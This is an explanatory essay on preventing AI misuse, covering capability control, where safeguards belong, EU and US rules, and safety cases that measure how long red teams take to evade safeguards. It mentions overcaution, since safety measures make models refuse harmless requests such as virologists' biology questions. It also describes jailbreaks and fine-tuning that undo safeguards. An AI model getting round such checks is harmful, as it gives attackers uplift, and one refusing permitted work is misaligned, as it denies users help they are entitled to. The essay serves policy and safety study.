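*Position*, the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, argues that *capability control* should be a separate goal from alignment. They use "alignment" to mean making a model follow human intentions and values, which often depends on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be inappropriate elsewhere, and attackers can lie about the context. Capability control sets limits that apply in every context. For example, no user could get detailed guidance on making a human pathogen deadlier, whatever reason they gave.

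The paper divides the available methods into three layers.

| Layer | Examples | Main weakness | If the weights are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering or selecting training text | The developer must find almost all the relevant material | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Learning | Training refusals, unlearning | Often hides a capability without removing it | Further training can undo it |
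| System | Classifiers, monitoring, limits on tools | Classifiers and monitors make mistakes | Whoever runs the model can leave it out |

Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to combine layers of protection, because none is sufficient alone. They consider data the strongest layer for open-weight models. If the model rebuilds dangerous knowledge by reasoning, they consider controls around the model the best protection. Some of these controls can give firm guarantees, for example by preventing a model from using a banking tool.

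The paper's goal is close to a limit on how much dangerous help a model can give, which a product specification can't provide. The paper acknowledges that current methods don't reach this goal and that no test can yet certify that a capability is absent. Separating capability control from alignment is still useful, because a developer that treats dangerous knowledge as part of alignment may concentrate on training refusals and neglect the other layers. The paper also conjectures that capability control causes most of the performance loss that developers attribute to alignment. Its main evidence is that safety measures make models refuse harmless requests, which is suggestive but doesn't show how much of the loss those measures cause.

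Siddiqui and colleagues argue that even a fully aligned model would need separate limits to prevent dangerous help, because alignment depends on context, which attackers can exploit. A hard limit would stop an attacker who poses as a student, but it would also turn away real students, and they admit they have no clean solution to this conflict.

Another objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove without damaging general reasoning. The evidence supports this more for hacking than for biology. *Deep Ignorance* removed a body of biological facts without visible damage to unrelated abilities, while Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill along with its programming skill. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that imperfect removal is still worthwhile if it makes the capability harder or more expensive to recover. A computing bill of less than $100 wouldn't deter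 an organised group that already had the data. But having to find the data and learn how to retrain a model could still stop many novices, who depend most on a model's help.

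## Who should prevent misuse: the developer, the product builder or others?

The model's developer should be mainly responsible for preventing the most serious misuse, such as help with biological weapons, because its safeguards can cover every product built on the model and nobody can undo the harm. Product builders and people outside the AI industry have a larger role in preventing other misuse, since they often know things about the user or the target that the developer doesn't. European law makes developers mainly responsible for dangerous capabilities, while US federal policy relies mostly on voluntary action by developers.

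### The case for defences outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on circumstances the model can't see. An attacker can leave them out, so even a model that follows its rules perfectly may help. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

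Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the attacker never shows the model, so the text of the email is harmless. A model could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all, including honest marketing.

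They make a similar argument about biology. Most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They also mention the sceptics' argument that the information is already public and the hard steps are physical.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, and a model shouldn't reproduce copyrighted text it has memorised. They originally also listed sexual images of people who haven't consented, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone has consented. They still consider it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudes, because users lose much less than they would if it refused all emails. By this reasoning, a refusal can be right even when the model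 lacks context, as long as it blocks little of value.

For everything else, Narayanan and Kapoor want defences at the places where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. They also favour monitoring, which they consider much easier than building safety into a model. An analyst reviewing an account can look at hundreds of requests together, and may have the attack itself as evidence of what the user intended. The risk of suspension or prosecution might also deter some attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. That would include an airline running an open-weight model on its own servers.

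The phishing argument still holds, because better models don't get any more information about the attacker's plans. The biology argument has weakened since 2024, because public information alone was not enough for the novices in the computer-based trial. Monitoring usually finds users only after they have the answer, which matters most for weapons.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology comes to a similar view from safety engineering. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe argues that a model can be reliable by itself, but only a whole system can be safe, including its users, its operators and their procedures. For example, a facial recognition system can be accurate and still help someone persecute a minority. A system can also be safe even if one part of it is unreliable. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong,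 but flights remain safe because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

The forecast example suggests designing the rest of the system so that a bad output does no damage. An airline can do this for refunds by having staff check unusual ones before paying them. It can't do this for dangerous instructions, because it has no later step to catch the mistake.

Dobbe wants the people using a model to reconsider using it if nobody can find an acceptable way to deal with its unsafe outputs. For safety-critical settings, Dobbe suggests simpler systems that engineers can analyse. This supports using the fixed replies and narrow models that offer a guarantee for the help desk. Dobbe also objects to leaving foreseeable malfunctions to ordinary users, who can't be expected to spot them. The same objection applies to a developer that knows its model can help with an attack and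 leaves the problem to an airline.

A cybersecurity practitioner makes a more practical case for safety work by product builders in the 2026 essay *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*. The author uses "factory-gate fallacy" to mean the belief that a developer can finish safety work before releasing a model. According to the essay, nine industries, including cybersecurity, aviation and medicine, have already rejected that belief. For example, a cloud company secures its data centres, but its customers must secure what they run there. In 2011, US banking regulators issued guidance that made banks manage the risks of the financial models they use, even when a supplier built them.

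Under the essay's proposal, staffing would depend on how many people a system reaches. A system used by fewer than a thousand people a week would need one part-time owner with the authority to halt it. One that reaches more than a million a week would need separate teams to run it, check it and audit it. A large airline's help desk could well reach that many.

These comparisons are a good reason for builders to employ people who understand AI safety. They apply less well to the pass-through hazard, because in most of the nine industries the operator is close to the harm. A hospital can notice that a medicine makes its patients ill, but an airline would probably never learn that someone had used its help desk to prepare an attack in another country, so its knowledge of its own operations would help little.

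The author makes an exception for attacks that could cause mass casualties. No builder could recover from such an attack, so the author argues that refusals, capability tests and red-teaming by developers must be the binding controls. The author calls concentrated control in these cases "not just defensible but mandatory". The author considers them a small share of the whole safety problem, but they include the worst biological and cyber hazards that a product can inherit.

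### When a safeguard belongs in the model

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe thinks they make important points but go too far. In O'Keefe's view, some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and deciding where each one belongs takes skill. O'Keefe therefore rejects any blanket statement that rules out either place.

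Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the two sides disagree mainly about how many there are. For weapons, the answer depends largely on whether dangerous requests resemble requests for emails or requests for nudes. If a developer can identify a set of requests that are very dangerous and rarely legitimate, refusing them all does more good than harm, even though the model can't determine anyone's intentions.

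Experience with Fable 5 suggests that the answer depends on the user. Most people rarely encountered its safeguards, but for a virologist, blocking most biology requests is almost as restrictive as refusing all emails. O'Keefe's position fits this evidence better than a general rule against safeguards in the model. Under that position, the developer still needs help from someone who can tell which users are virologists.

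### The debate applied to three products

The argument about missing context is weakest for the airline's help desk. No passenger needs it to explain how to alter a virus or break into a network, so the airline and the developer can both block such requests without knowing the passenger's intentions, and doing so would inconvenience almost no customers. Phishing remains a problem in principle, since someone could ask the help desk for a polite message and use it in a fraud. Neither company would notice, but the attacker could have gotten the same message from any free chatbot.

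Narayanan and Kapoor have a much stronger case with the biology tutor, because a student and an attacker can send the same question. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should receive answers that could be used for good or harm. The paper calls its proposal high-level, and an attacker could steal a verified user's password. Still, a university that checks enrolment could give its students access to ordinary virology while the developer kept blocking the most dangerous material for everyone.

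With the coding assistant, more parties have knowledge that could help prevent misuse. Its builder could check that a customer controls the code before letting the assistant search it for exploitable flaws. The developer might notice someone using the same technique against many companies' software. The people who maintain the software can fix a flaw whichever tool found it, which protects them even from attackers who never used the assistant. This makes the advice to defend the target convincing in this case.

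### What each party can see and stop

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes the technical safeguards that developers and product builders apply to models and products from *societal safeguards*, which operate outside them. Societal safeguards include controls on physical materials and supply chains. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can compare an order with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is, without knowing about the customer's conversations with a model.

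| Party | What it knows | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What the model can do, and patterns of misuse across products | Dangerous answers wherever its safeguards run | Requests that look harmless, or misuse of downloaded weights |
| Product builder | The product's purpose and often the user's identity | Off-topic requests and repeated abuse by one account | An attacker who moves to another product |
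| DNA supplier | What a customer ordered and where it will go | The sale of a dangerous sequence | Attacks that don't need the order, or orders from a careless competitor |
| Network defender | Its own systems and their normal traffic | Malicious emails and attacks on flaws it has fixed | Attacks on flaws it hasn't found or fixed |
| Government | Intelligence about attackers, and the results of classified tests | Release of some models, and further attacks by people it prosecutes | An attack it learns about too late |

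Narayanan and Kapoor mention the principle of the *least-cost avoider*, which gives responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. This would make the developer responsible for preventing dangerous biological answers, because it can build one good classifier with expert help and run it for a thousand products, whose builders would otherwise each need experts they don't have. By the same principle, a builder that already knows its users, such as a university, should check their identities.

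The developer also has a reason not to test its model too thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a developer finds its model is useful for hacking and can't prevent that use, it must either hold the model back or admit to releasing something dangerous. They therefore want outside groups to lead such testing and to use it as an early warning for defenders. Developers have since published alarming results about their own models despite this incentive, but outsiders can't tell what else they found.

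### European rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. The strictest rules for models apply to those with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers can use a code of practice from July 2025, which covers both biological weapons and cyber attacks, to show that they comply. The Article 55 duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Act let the European Commission begin to enforce them a year later.

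Developers of general-purpose models must also give product builders information about what a model can and can't do, with an exception for some open-source models. This information could help an airline choose a model, but the rule doesn't require the airline to do anything about weapons.

The rules for *high-risk* systems depend on a system's purpose. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* summarises them as covering uses such as credit scoring, medical triage, hiring and critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses such a system must have competent people oversee it, monitor how it works, make sure the input data is relevant and keep logs. A company takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it puts its own name on the system, changes it substantially or repurposes it for a high-risk use.

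An airline's help desk and a coding assistant would normally fall outside this category. The biology tutor might fall inside it if it graded students, because the Act also lists some educational uses, but the aim there would be to protect students from unfair grades. So a product's high-risk status is a poor guide to whether it could help an attacker.

Those rules do not yet apply. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. The delay does not affect the duties for models with systemic risk.

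A builder that modifies a model can take on a developer's duties for its modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. An airline that fine-tuned a model on old letters would use far less.

The Commission's threshold is a poor guide to danger. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, retraining models on less than 0.1% as much text as they had originally learned from wore down the best protection. The computing power needed for training rises roughly in line with the amount of text, so a builder could put hazardous knowledge back into a model using less than 1/300 of the computing power set by the threshold. Testing how the modified model behaves would be more informative than counting calculations, but harder to apply.

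### American rules and promises

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers cyber capabilities but not biology. It told agencies to develop classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

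The order does more for network defenders. It created a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

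*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without seeing it, outsiders can't judge how much protection the testing gives.

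On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

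Some American rules are mandatory. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes in its summary of the executive order. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The federal government also has stronger powers than those in the June order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

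| Measure | Who has duties | Relevance to dangerous help | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Developers | Biological and cyber | In force |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Builders and users of certain systems | Incidental | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US executive order of June 2 | Federal agencies | Cyber only | In force, voluntary for developers |
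| White House accord | Six companies | Biological, chemical and cyber | Voluntary |
| California's frontier model law | The largest developers | Biological and cyber | In force since January 2026 |

None of these measures requires an airline to check whether its help desk could assist an attacker. That is defensible when the developer's safeguards are strong, because the airline could add little. But it leaves a gap when a builder chooses a model with weak safeguards or runs an open-weight model without classifiers.

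### Turning safeguard tests into an estimate of risk

A developer with this duty still has to show that it has done enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to make a serious difference. In a *control* case, the developer accepts that the model is capable enough, but argues that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. A company that says this about a model can no longer rely on an inability case for it.

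Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out a control case for an imaginary developer. They measure safeguards by the time it takes to get past them:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need.
2. The developer pays a red team to get useful answers to these requests. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the answer from a version of the model without safeguards.
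3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds this to the red team's time.
4. The developer combines the results into a curve that shows how much time an attacker needs to get any given number of requests answered.

The curve then feeds an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm the AI assistant adds. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

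where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world without any assistant. The difference is the uplift.

Safeguards enter the calculation by making everything take longer. Suppose an attacker would send Q requests a day to an assistant without safeguards, and let E(r) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. Then

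p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The attacker ends up with the same chance of success, but only after spending E(r) more time. Many will give up first.

Suppose one person a year attempts an attack, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the person works on it long enough and no chance otherwise.

| Situation | Days of work needed | Attackers willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year |
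|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 120 | 6% | 0.006 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 0.050 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 10% | 0.010 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 0.044 successes a year. Safeguards that take 60 days to evade cut this by about 90%, to 0.004, even though they can all be evaded. A developer could therefore make a safety case without proving that its model resists every jailbreak.

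Since new jailbreaks appear after release, Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working while the model is available. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They tested this delay in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers needed time to use the jailbreak. That result depends on the example figures they chose, and a month would be too long for an attack that takes a few days.

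The method covers novices with less than $30,000 to spend, but not trained scientists. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly when an attacker needs only a small number of requests, and they call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt biological attacks or how long they persist, so these inputs are guesses, and the final estimate can't be more certain than they are. The measured time to evade safeguards is more reliable, and it would be useful even to someone who distrusted the rest of the method.

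The formula can also account for the other parties in the table. Clymer and colleagues note that societal measures can reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does. For instance, a DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order lowers p(t), and a hospital that can quickly restore its computers lowers D.

### What a product builder could use

An airline can't sensibly estimate how many people plan biological attacks, but it could measure how long its help desk takes to defeat. Testers would try the same requests on the help desk and on the developer's own chatbot. If the help desk took at least as long to defeat, it would give attackers no shortcut. The airline would need the developer or a specialist to run the test, or it could use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous requests, as Zhu and colleagues did.

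The builder would also have to supply evidence that the developer's safety case can't contain:

- The developer's classifiers check all of the product's traffic, and updates to them reach the product promptly. The imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours.
- The system prompt, the tools and any fine-tuning haven't made the model more willing or able to help.
- Bans cost an attacker time. The imaginary developer checks its users' identities, but a passenger who can open an anonymous chat can return a minute after a ban. Asking for a booking reference would help.
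- Someone at the airline can shut down the help desk, and the developer knows how to reach them.

Developers need this evidence as much as builders do. A safety case of this kind assumes that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those attackers will meet. If the developer tests only its own chatbot, a single product with weaker safeguards can make that assumption false. In the invented example, suppose that evading the safeguards takes 60 days in the chatbot but only 10 in one company's product. An attempt through that product then takes 40 days in total, and suppose that 40% of attackers would spend that long. Once attackers find the product, the expected number of successes rises from 0.010 to 0.040 a year, and they regain more than three quarters of the uplift the unprotected model would give them. The developer would have to test a range of products built on its model, set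 minimum conditions in its contracts and cut off builders that don't meet them.
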